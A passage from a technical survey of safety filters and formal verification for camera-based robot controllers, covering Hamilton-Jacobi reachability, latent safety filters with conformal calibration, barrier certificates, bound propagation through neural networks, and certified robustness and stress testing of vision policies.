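This sum is zero when every safe image has a margin of at least δ and every failure image has a margin of at most −δ. If δ were zero, the sum would also be zero for a network that outputs a margin of zero for every image.

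The labels mark only failures that are already visible. If the robot has just jerked the bag upwards and the sweets are sliding towards the opening, the image is still labelled safe, although no action can prevent the spill. The filter therefore has to learn which states make failure unavoidable.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory that finds every state from which failure is unavoidable. It gives each state s a value V(s), which is the lowest margin the system will meet from then on if it always takes the safest action. The value satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

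V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

This equation takes a minimum instead of adding up rewards, so nothing can compensate for a failure the way later successes can in ordinary reinforcement learning.

An example system has three states, A, B and C. From A it can stay or move to B, and B leads only to C, a failure state that the system cannot leave. The margins are 2 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C.

- C has a value of −1.
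- B has a value of min(1, −1) = −1.
- A has a value of 2, because the system can stay there.

The classifier labels B as safe, but B's value shows that failure is unavoidable from there, so the filter blocks the move from A to B. A shield with a finite look-ahead would miss the failure if enough states labeled as safe lay between A and C, but the equation passes the value of −1 back along a chain of any length.

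The equation does not fully determine A's value, however. Any number v between −1 and 2 satisfies v = min(2, max(v, −1)), so a learning algorithm could settle on the wrong one. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use the discounted version that also underlies ShieldVLA's safety critic. It has exactly one solution:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ·min{ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)]}

Here z′ is the next latent state and E averages over the model's predictions for it. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the values of A and C are still 2 and −1. The value of B is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so the filter still blocks the move.

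Discounting can make a doomed state look safe, as in ShieldVLA, and the effect grows with the distance to failure. If a doomed state is k steps from C and every state on the way has a margin of 1, its value is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive from seven steps away, so a filter that blocks only negative values would let the system enter such a state. With γ = 0.99, the value stays negative up to 68 steps away. Nakamura and colleagues also use a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4 in their manipulation experiments.

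The average in the equation can hide rare failures. If an action leads 90 per cent of the time to a state with a value of 1, and otherwise to a state with a value of −1, the average is 0.8 and the filter permits the action. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the filter could instead use the worst of several sampled predictions. The problem does not arise with DINO-WM, which makes a single prediction for each action.

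No computer can solve the equation exactly for a latent state with hundreds of dimensions. Nakamura and colleagues approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, training a value network and a backup policy on futures that the world model generates. The robot can therefore learn to avoid spills without causing more of them. During operation, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If that state's value is above the threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

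### Tests with a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. This problem is small enough to solve exactly, so they could choose 250 starting states from which a perfect controller avoids the obstacle. A backup policy trained on the car's exact state and dynamics avoided it from 246 of them, and one trained in a world model built from images and the car's heading avoided it from 240. Approximating the value function thus caused four failures even with perfect information, and learning the state and dynamics from observations added six more.

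In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. The task policy was a Dreamer agent with a penalty for toppling blocks. For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues also filtered it with SQRL, a constrained-MDP method that estimates the risk of a violation and blocks actions above a risk limit. Each method ran 50 times.

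| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter did best on every measure, but the drop from 18 violations to 10 could be due to chance, and one run in five still ended with a toppled block. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, after they had fallen.

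Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills. They then deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. Once the seal was removed, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

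The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognises these bags as similar but that the dynamics model has never learned how they move.

### Why the exact guarantee does not carry over

With the exact value function and exact dynamics, the filter would impose a hard constraint. If V(s) ≥ 0, the undiscounted equation implies that s is safe and that some action leads to another state with nonnegative value. The states with nonnegative value therefore form an invariant set, in which the system can stay forever.

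In a latent safety filter, the classifier, the dynamics and the value function are all learned, and an error in any of them can break this argument. The classifier may miss a sweet behind the gripper, the dynamics model may wrongly predict that the bag will hold, or the value network may assign too high a value to a state from which failure is inevitable. A threshold of 0.3 would allow for an error of up to 0.3 in the value of a proposed action, but nobody has shown that the error stays within such a limit for the bag. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances, and that even a perfect solution of the latent equation would protect the robot only from failures as its world model represents them.

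### Futures outside the training data

Gaps in the training data can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model without any right turns, the filter treated every state that needed a right turn as unsafe. It is more dangerous for the training data to lack examples of a particular failure. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the training data never show a car entering a forbidden rectangle. When the model simulates the car driving into the rectangle, the car jumps to a safe place elsewhere. In the three-state system, a model trained without examples of C might similarly predict that B leads back to A. The value of B would then be 1, and the filter would permit the move.

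Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state, each as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to disagree where they have little. UNISafe measures this disagreement as

u = (entropy of the combined prediction) − (average entropy of the separate predictions)

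Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. Subtracting the average removes randomness that the networks agree on, such as sensor noise. If two networks predict the same bell curve, u is zero however wide the curve is. If their curves have equal spread but means four standard deviations apart, u is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks.

UNISafe then replaces the margin with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where u is the disagreement between the networks, ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a scaling factor. Suppose ε is 0.2, κ is 1 and u is 0.6 for the false transition from B to A. The predicted state has a margin of −0.4 instead of 2. With γ = 0.9, B's value becomes 0.1 − 0.36 = −0.26, and the filter blocks the move although C never appeared in the model's training data.

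Seo and colleagues choose ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past scores into a threshold with a known error rate. If a developer has one score from each of 99 past runs, the method assumes that these and the next score are exchangeable, meaning that all orders of the 100 scores are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the 95th smallest of the old scores. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, even if the network that produced them is poor.

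The steps of a run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Seo and colleagues therefore give each run a single score, a high quantile of the disagreement across its steps.

The resulting guarantee limits false alarms but not missed hazards. In most runs that resemble the training data, the filter treats only a few steps as unfamiliar. The guarantee cannot limit how many unfamiliar steps the filter misses, because the calibration runs contain none. The model can also be wrong about a familiar transition. Seo and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the component that flags unfamiliar steps and that the complete filter can still fail.

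The filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions in a simulation where a robot arm must pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The last row of the table uses a simpler measure of uncertainty that does not separate disagreement from noise.

| Filter | Failures | Safe successes | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
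| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the simpler measure | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

With this many runs, the drop in the failure rate from 30 to 20 per cent is solid evidence that the uncertainty threshold helps. But UNISafe also overrode the policy about five times as often as the plain latent filter.

A threshold can also adapt during operation. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare the value predicted for each action with a value calculated after the next image arrives. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current allowance, it counts as an error. The filter then updates a running error target αₜ:

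αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adaptation, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. Errors lower αₜ, which increases the allowance and makes the filter more cautious. The error rate converges to α even if conditions change, but it may do so slowly. With α and the starting value of αₜ both at 5 per cent and λ at 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate over the first 1,000 steps is at most 14.6 per cent.

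In two simulated driving tasks with camera images, this method led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold. However, the same learned networks produce both the prediction and the value calculated after the next image. If they fail to detect a hazard both times, the filter records no error, so Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define a failure during operation by supplying an image of it. Its conformal guarantee covers the similarity measure between the current latent state and that image. The method then applies the same threshold to the learned value function, assuming that the function's errors are small.

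### Hazards that the image does not show

Measuring disagreement doesn't help when the image lacks the relevant information, because all the networks lack it too and may agree on a wrong prediction. In the hotplate experiment by Kim and colleagues, the colour images lacked the temperature, and the filter that used only those images usually let the wax overheat. They found that colour images removed 22 per cent of the uncertainty about the safety label, while infrared images removed 80 per cent. A classifier's overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. It was 87 per cent on colour images, mainly because most of the images were safe. The average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe images was only 63 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

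The filter that used infrared only during training relied on a world model that receives colour images but has to reconstruct the infrared images too. This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it could not judge the temperature well. It stepped in at an average brightness of 0.52 on the infrared scale, where the failure limit is 0.75. The filter with an infrared camera stepped in at an average of 0.70, with just over a third of the spread. The filter without the camera had probably learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but not how to tell how hot the wax was.

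Sometimes an image shows a failure only once it has happened. Kim and colleagues had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 pours from a full bottle, a model that used only colour images predicted a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper did so only once.

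Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to choose the predicted spill probability at which the filter steps in. They calibrated it on the 50 recorded spills, so their guarantee limits missed hazards, whereas Seo and colleagues' guarantee limits false alarms. To meet the target of letting through about 12 per cent of spills, the colour-only filter had to stop any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2 per cent or more, while the threshold for the filter with touch was 24 per cent.

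With a full bottle, both filters let the robot spill rice in 14 per cent of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the colour-only filter allowed 18 per cent of pours and the filter with touch allowed 60 per cent. Calibration therefore made the colour-only filter about as safe as the other despite its poorer information, but did so by making it block most harmless pours.

### Certificates for an encoder that discards information

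Conformal prediction gives error rates, not hard constraints. Another line of work tries to prove safety with a latent barrier function, which is a control barrier function φ(z) defined on the latent state. The proof must show that the true state is safe whenever φ(z) is high enough.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, build on a 2025 theorem by Lutkus and colleagues that allows for errors in the latent dynamics. Suppose the model's prediction of how fast z changes is never wrong by more than η. Let L be the largest amount by which φ can change per unit of z, and let k be the rate constant in the barrier condition. Along the true motion,

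dφ/dt ≥ −kφ − Lη

When φ reaches −Lη/k, the right side is zero, so φ cannot fall further. If L is 1, η is 0.2 and k is 4, model error reduces the margin by 0.05. The theorem also assumes that the encoder maps no unsafe state into the certified region. Checking this requires knowing which true states map to each latent state.

Mootz and colleagues also describe a set-based method that Wu and colleagues published in 2026. It starts from an estimate of the true state with a bounded error, encodes every state within that bound and requires the certificate to hold for all of them. This revealed cases where checking only the estimate wrongly indicated safety. The method depends on the error bound. A better sensor would tighten it but would not stop the encoder from mapping safe and unsafe states to the same latent state.

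Mootz and colleagues ask when a certificate remains valid with such an encoder. Their example is a cart that balances a pole and must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track. Suppose the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on these two quantities and the force on the cart, so the latent model can be perfectly accurate. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs in which the pole started identically but the cart did not. The latent states and commands were the same throughout, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. As with identical camera images, a monitor that receives only the latent states and commands cannot distinguish the runs, here even with a complete record of them.

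There is a proof that no certificate exists for a constructed system in which the discarded quantity never affects the latent state, grows without limit, and keeps lowering safety as it grows. If the loss of safety levels off instead, a cautious certificate can allow for the worst case.

If the discarded quantity stays bounded, their main theorem can give a usable guarantee. Let h(x) measure the safety of the true state x, with negative values for unsafe states. All reachable states that share a latent state form a group called a fibre, and the designer picks one reference state in each. The fibre defect D is the furthest that h can fall below its value at the reference state. The theorem then gives

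h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D

The filter must therefore enforce φ ≥ D + Lη/k to guarantee safety. Model error can then lower φ no further than D, and h stays at or above zero.

For example, suppose a visible quantity stays at 0.5 and the true safety is 0.5 − 0.5y, where y is hidden. The visible quantity raises y, which decays at rate a and starts at no more than 0.8. A barrier that ignores y always equals 0.5. If a is 0.8, y never exceeds 0.8, so D is 0.4 and the true safety is at least 0.1. If a is 0.25, y approaches 2 and the true safety falls to −0.5, while the barrier stays at 0.5. The latent model is exact in both cases, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the danger.

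The theorem has several assumptions:

- The limit η on the model's error applies to every state in the domain, not just to recorded ones.
- D is finite over all reachable states.
- φ(z) is never higher than the true safety of the reference state.
- The barrier condition still holds after the designer raises the threshold.
- The encoder is a fixed, smooth function of the current state. This excludes the recurrent encoders of Dreamer models, which also use earlier images.

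For linear systems with a linear safety function, Mootz and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, a certificate with a finite margin is possible if and only if safety does not depend on any hidden quantity that grows by itself. An engineer who knows the system's equations can check for this dependence before training.

They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, half of them with the extra requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent state. This requirement reduced the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03. With k = 4, the two margins left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement and for none of the 29 usable encoders without it. The latent model's error did not indicate which encoders would have a usable safe region, since on average it was slightly larger for those with the requirement.

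A world model can therefore predict accurately and still be a poor basis for a safety proof. However, these encoders received the cart's physical state, not images. Mootz and colleagues also estimated η and D from samples, so their results compare the encoders but don't certify any of them.

### How much caution an encoder forces on a filter

A robot with only a camera cannot compute the fibre defect, which requires the true state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* instead uses recorded transitions labelled safe or hazardous. It groups transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells, and defines the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell that contains one, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe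 transitions it can refuse.

Suppose one cell has 40 safe transitions and no hazards, another has 50 safe transitions and one hazard, and a third has 10 safe transitions and 20 hazards. The overlap is 60 per cent. Accepting the one hazard in the second cell would reduce refusals to 10 per cent, so a few stray hazards can greatly increase the overlap. The overlap also depends on cell size. In the planner's latent space, using 200 cells instead of 100 lowered the overlap from about 96 to about 85 per cent. The measure is useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it does not give the refusal rate of a real filter, which can make different decisions within a cell.

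The experiments used camera images of 64 by 64 pixels, together with the position and speed of a ball that a planner steers through a maze. A block stands in a random place and is visible only in the images. The study compares three designs:

- A classifier reads the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels. Kim and colleagues use this design, as do Nath and colleagues in *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), who combine conformal prediction with robust planning to obtain probabilistic safety.
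- The safety labels also help to train the world model, so the planner and the filter share one latent state.
- A separate encoder learns only from the safety labels, and the world model stays as it is.

Training the world model with the labels hardly reduced the overlap, which remained at about 95 per cent, whereas the separate encoder more than halved it. To see what each encoder kept, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state judged both scenes correctly in none of the pairs, compared with 10 per cent for the jointly trained version and 86 per cent for the separate encoder. The block was visible in every scene, so the planner's encoder had discarded it.

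Conformal calibration set all three filters to accept at most 2 per cent of hazards. The accompanying theorem assumes that calibration hazards and new hazards are exchangeable, that the dynamics are deterministic, and that the backup policy, here braking, keeps the ball safe when started from any state where the filter may use it. Under these assumptions, each time the planner proposes a hazardous action, the system has at most a 2 per cent probability of leaving the set of recoverable states.

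In the tests, all three filters accepted about 2 per cent of hazards overall. But the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15.3 per cent of the hazards that the block caused, compared with 2.9 per cent for the filter on the separate encoder. Hazards from the walls were more common and easier to detect, so they kept the average low. A bound on the average can therefore hold even when the failure rate for one type of hazard is much higher.

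The researchers then ran the planner with each filter. The table gives the share of solvable episodes that reached the goal and the share of all episodes that ended in a collision.

| Filter | Goals reached | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent state | 32% | 0% | 1% |
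| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The filter with the separate encoder removed most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached, while the other two learned filters stopped the planner in most episodes. The ball hit walls more often with the separate encoder than with the other two, partly because that filter let the ball keep moving. These results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration hazards also came from random actions, and a planner proposes different ones, so the 2 per cent bound does not formally apply to the runs in the table.

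## Proving simple control tasks safe by bounding every possible image

Most of the shields described so far need a detector, a depth measurement or a world model while the system runs. Verifying a policy in advance instead requires a description of how the state determines the image. Engineers can write this description for a few standard test problems and some simple sensors. The verifier then uses bound propagation, which takes a range of possible inputs to a network and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output.

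### How bounds pass through a network

A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels. The first lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. Their difference is smallest at 0.4 − 0.5 and largest at 0.6 − 0.3, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.3.

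This interval is exact if the pixels vary independently. Now suppose that the pixels can only brighten or darken together, so that x₁ = 0.5 + s and x₂ = 0.4 + s, with s between −0.1 and 0.1. Each pixel has the same range as before, but their difference is always 0.1, and so is the output. Treating the pixels as independent replaces this single value with a range of width 0.3. When an object moves in front of a camera, hundreds of pixels change together, and the overestimate can be far larger.

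Interval arithmetic also ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose the next layer computes y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ and the pixels are independent again. Interval arithmetic subtracts a number between 0.4 and 0.6 from a number between 0 and 0.3, which gives a range from −0.6 to −0.1. The true range is −0.5 to −0.3, because y always equals minus the smaller of the two pixels.

CROWN, a widely used verification method, keeps such links by using linear bounds. If the input z of a ReLU is always positive or always negative, the function is a straight line over that range and needs no approximation. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, CROWN encloses the function between two lines:

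λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the function's graph. The slope λ of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1, and a common rule sets it to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. In the example, l is −0.1 and u is 0.3, so

z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.075

CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its bounding lines until only the network's inputs remain. Here that means substituting x₁ − x₂ for z:

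−x₂ ≤ y ≤ −0.25x₁ − 0.75x₂ + 0.075

CROWN inserts the pixel ranges only at this point, which bounds y between −0.5 and −0.25. This range is half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic, and its lower end is exact. The remaining error comes from neurons whose input can have either sign. Wider input ranges produce more such neurons and looser lines, so linear bounds work best on small sets of images.

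### Certificates for small pixel changes

Researchers first applied these bounds to reinforcement learning agents whose input contains slight noise or deliberate tampering. Many such agents learn a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total reward that will follow it, and take the action with the highest Q-value. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a defence called CARRL to these agents after training. CARRL uses linear bounds to find the lowest Q-value each action could have if the true input lies within a distance ε of the observed one, then takes the action for which this lowest value is highest. For example, if swerving has a Q-value of 8 that could be as low as 2, and braking has a Q-value of 5 that could be as low as 4, CARRL brakes.

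On CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, an adversary that altered the four state variables by up to 0.075 reduced the average reward from 200 to 105. CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. Computing the bounds took less than a millisecond per step, but the network had only two layers of four neurons. The certificate applies to the network's estimate of future reward, so it is misleading if that estimate is wrong. In a collision-avoidance task with a large ε, CARRL ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

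In CARRL's Atari Pong test, an adversary moves the ball down by a few pixels. CARRL runs the image network once for each possible true position of the ball, instead of propagating bounds through the network. For a shift of up to seven pixels, this takes eight runs. The approach is practical because the possible images differ only in the height of the ball.

Other papers built bounds into training. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) did this for Atari-sized networks with an existing method for provably robust training. SA-DQN, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), penalises an agent if any permitted change to the image could make a different action look better. On four Atari games, each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, or one grey level. The method also gives an action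 certification rate, the share of frames in which no permitted change can alter the action.

RADIAL, introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), similarly trains on verification bounds. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) reports that RADIAL's agents kept high rewards in four games at tolerances of one and three grey levels. But both SA-DQN and RADIAL used a simplified setup in which the agent saw one frame instead of the usual four, so the input did not show how fast the ball was moving.

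Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, replaced bound propagation with randomised smoothing, which scales better to large networks. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times and average the resulting Q-values. The average changes only gradually with the image, so the best action stays the same within a certified radius:

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

Here q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 1, q₁ is 0.7 and q₂ is 0.5, the radius is 0.26. The radius limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Brightening every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by one grey level gives 0.33, so this certificate would not cover that change.

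CROP also bounds the total reward in deterministic games. It plays out every sequence of actions that perturbations of a given size could cause and takes the lowest score as the bound. If the perturbation leaves two possible actions in each of 20 frames, there can be about a million sequences. In Pong, this search gave non-zero bounds only for a small range of perturbations.

Later certificates are stronger but have the same purpose. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports smoothed agents with better certificates and higher reward under attack, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have a larger certified radius. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), Li, Panda and Xiang bound a measure that penalises variable rewards as well as low ones. They found that moderately risk-averse training generally raised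 the certified bounds, while too much risk aversion lowered them. A bound on reward proves safety only if every violation would push the reward below that bound, and ordinary game scores rarely have that property.

### An unchanged action can still end in a crash

A proof that small changes to one frame cannot alter a policy's action is weak evidence that the policy is safe. The action may already be wrong, and a policy that always accelerates passes this test on every frame. The proof also covers only images close to the one tested, and the next image may be far outside that set once the vehicle has moved.

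For steering and other continuous actions, the certificate usually limits how much the action can change, and small changes can add up. Suppose a vehicle corrects a tenth of its distance p from the centre of its lane at each step, and image noise can push it sideways by up to 0.05 metres:

p′ = 0.9p + e, with |e| ≤ 0.05

If the noise always pushes in the same direction, p approaches 0.5 metres, ten times the error in a single step. If the lane's edges are 0.4 metres from its centre, a vehicle that starts in the centre leaves the lane at step 16, even though every action stays within its certified limit.

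In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for sequences of this kind. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely disturbances that make a system fail. They tested a simulated light aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and takes one picture per second. A small network, trained on labelled images, turns each picture into a rudder command. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centre line after 20 seconds.

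At each step, the stress test chooses how much each pixel may change and which way to push the rudder. A verification tool called Marabou then finds the image change within that limit that moves the rudder furthest in that direction. The stress test therefore chooses one number per step instead of one for each of the 128 pixels in the reduced image. It receives a higher reward for smaller disturbances, which count as more likely, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

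When image changes were limited to 0.028 of the brightness range, about seven grey levels, the search pushed the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centre line in 26 steps. With a limit of 0.04, this took 11 steps. Random image changes never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres, even with a limit of 0.035. The successful attacks exploited the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, because the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed them. Developers can use a finding like this to improve the network.

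The search found no failure at a limit of 0.027, but it could have missed one. A run of about 40 steps with two choices at each has about a trillion possible sequences, and the search tried only some of them, from a single starting position. Julian and colleagues showed that the same attack succeeded or failed depending on where the aircraft started along the taxiway. They consider it intractable or impossible to prove that such systems never fail in the real world. Stress testing can quickly find failures, but proving a policy safe requires bounds on the whole closed loop.

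### From a set of states to a set of images

Estornell and colleagues compute such bounds for policies that receive rendered images. They treat the scene as a stack of flat pictures, one for each object, and specify how each picture moves as the state changes. The set of possible images then has only as many dimensions as the motion, regardless of how many pixels each image contains.

Acrobot, the two-link swinging arm, has two such objects. The first arm's picture rotates about a fixed point by the angle θ₁. The second arm's picture rotates by θ₂ and then moves to the end of the first arm, at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the first arm's length in pixels. (In the standard Acrobot software, θ₂ is the angle between the arms, so the second picture would have to rotate by θ₁ + θ₂.) If θ₁ is between 45 and 50 degrees, θ₂ is between 10 and 13 degrees, and r is 30 pixels, the joint between the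 arms can move by about 1.9 pixels horizontally and 1.8 vertically, and the second arm can turn by up to 3 degrees.

DeepG, an existing tool for bounding the effects of rotations and similar transformations, then bounds the value of every pixel in each picture from below and above with two linear functions of the motion. It fits these functions to sampled positions and bounds the largest error between the samples, so that the bounds hold for every position in the range.

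For example, suppose a pixel is dark until θ₁ reaches 46 degrees, brightens steadily as the arm's edge passes over it, and is fully bright from 48 degrees. Over the range from 45 to 50 degrees, valid bounds on its brightness p are

(θ₁ − 46)/4 ≤ p ≤ (θ₁ − 45)/3

An interval would allow the pixel any value between 0 and 1 at every angle. The linear bounds limit it to at most 0.17 at 45.5 degrees and require at least 0.875 at 49.5 degrees.

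Alpha compositing, a standard graphics technique, combines the layers into one image. Each object has a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers a pixel, 0 where it is absent and in between at its edges. With a background Y₀ and arms Y₁ and Y₂, the brightness of a pixel is

Y = Y₀(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + Y₁α₁(1 − α₂) + Y₂α₂

Suppose the first arm (brightness 0.2) fully covers a pixel, and the edge of the second arm (brightness 0.6) covers half of it. The background then contributes nothing, and the pixel's brightness is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. The masks move with the arms, so DeepG bounds them too. CROWN replaces the products in the formula with linear bounds.

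The resulting bounds on the whole image are still linear functions of the arms' positions. Estornell and colleagues modified CROWN to accept such functions as input, whereas the usual version starts from a fixed range for each pixel. In the two-pixel example, this change preserves both pixels' dependence on the same s. If DeepG's lines leave an error of up to 0.01 in each pixel, the difference between the pixels lies between 0.08 and 0.12, and so does the neuron's output. Fixed ranges would again give a range at least as wide as 0 to 0.3.

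CROWN propagates the image bounds through the policy to bound the action, and then through the dynamics f to get a set that contains all possible next states. Repeating the procedure on that set bounds the states after two steps, and so on. The bounds at each stage contain the true result, so the method is sound if the rendering formula and the dynamics are correct.

The method still loses precision between stages. Before each new time step, it reduces the set of states to a separate range for each variable, which discards any link between the variables. The published algorithm also passes the state range and the action range to the dynamics as separate inputs. The same separation produced the crude verifier's bound of ±58 in the first section, for a system that had almost stopped. Estornell and colleagues expect tighter results from bounding several steps together or splitting the starting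 set into smaller pieces.

### Reachable sets for CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot

Estornell and colleagues trained a six-layer policy with PPO for each of three standard tasks: CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a single arm upright) and Acrobot. The policies receive colour images of 25 by 25, 50 by 50 or 100 by 100 pixels. The largest contain 30,000 numbers, far more than most closed-loop verifiers accept.

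For all three tasks, the method produced useful reachable sets several time steps ahead. Earlier methods could not produce an outer bound for CartPole or Acrobot under such transformations even for a single step. But in the usual version of CartPole, each step lasts a fiftieth of a second, so five steps cover only a tenth of a second, and a pole that is still upright then may fall later. A proof without a time limit would require the reachable set to return inside the set it started from, which would make the starting set part of an invariant. The experiments measure the size of the reachable sets but do not check them against a specified unsafe set.

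To measure how tight the bounds were, Estornell and colleagues ran simulations from many starting states and computed the gap between the bound and the nearest simulated state. This gap, called slackness, grew with every time step. It was generally larger for larger images, particularly in Acrobot, where the second arm's angle had visibly looser bounds than the first arm's. Larger images may be harder to bound, but each image size also had its own policy, and some policies may behave less predictably. Slackness can also overstate the error, because the true reachable set may extend beyond the simulated states.

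The table gives the time in seconds needed to bound the images. It does not include the time for the policy and the dynamics.

| Image size in pixels | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

These times are moderate. Bounding Acrobot's images took only about five times as long at 100 by 100 pixels as at 25 by 25, despite the sixteenfold increase in pixels. Covering every position of both arms with ranges of 5 by 3 degrees would take 8,640 sets of images. At 26 seconds each, that is about 63 hours of computing, and the results could be reused for any policy that receives the same images. Velocities do not affect a still image, so they do not increase this time, but they greatly increase the number of state sets that a full proof must follow.

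The growth of the bounds over time is therefore a greater obstacle than the number of pixels. Adding objects is also harder than adding pixels, because every object needs a mask and a formula for its motion. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits simulators, where both are available, and that using it on real scenes would require a further guarantee that the simulated images match real camera images.

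### Exact models of simpler sensors

Some sensors have geometry simple enough that the verifier doesn't need to approximate the image. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) study a robot with a LiDAR scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along a fixed set of laser beams. The robot moves on a flat floor among obstacles with straight sides, and its policy turns the distances into movement commands.

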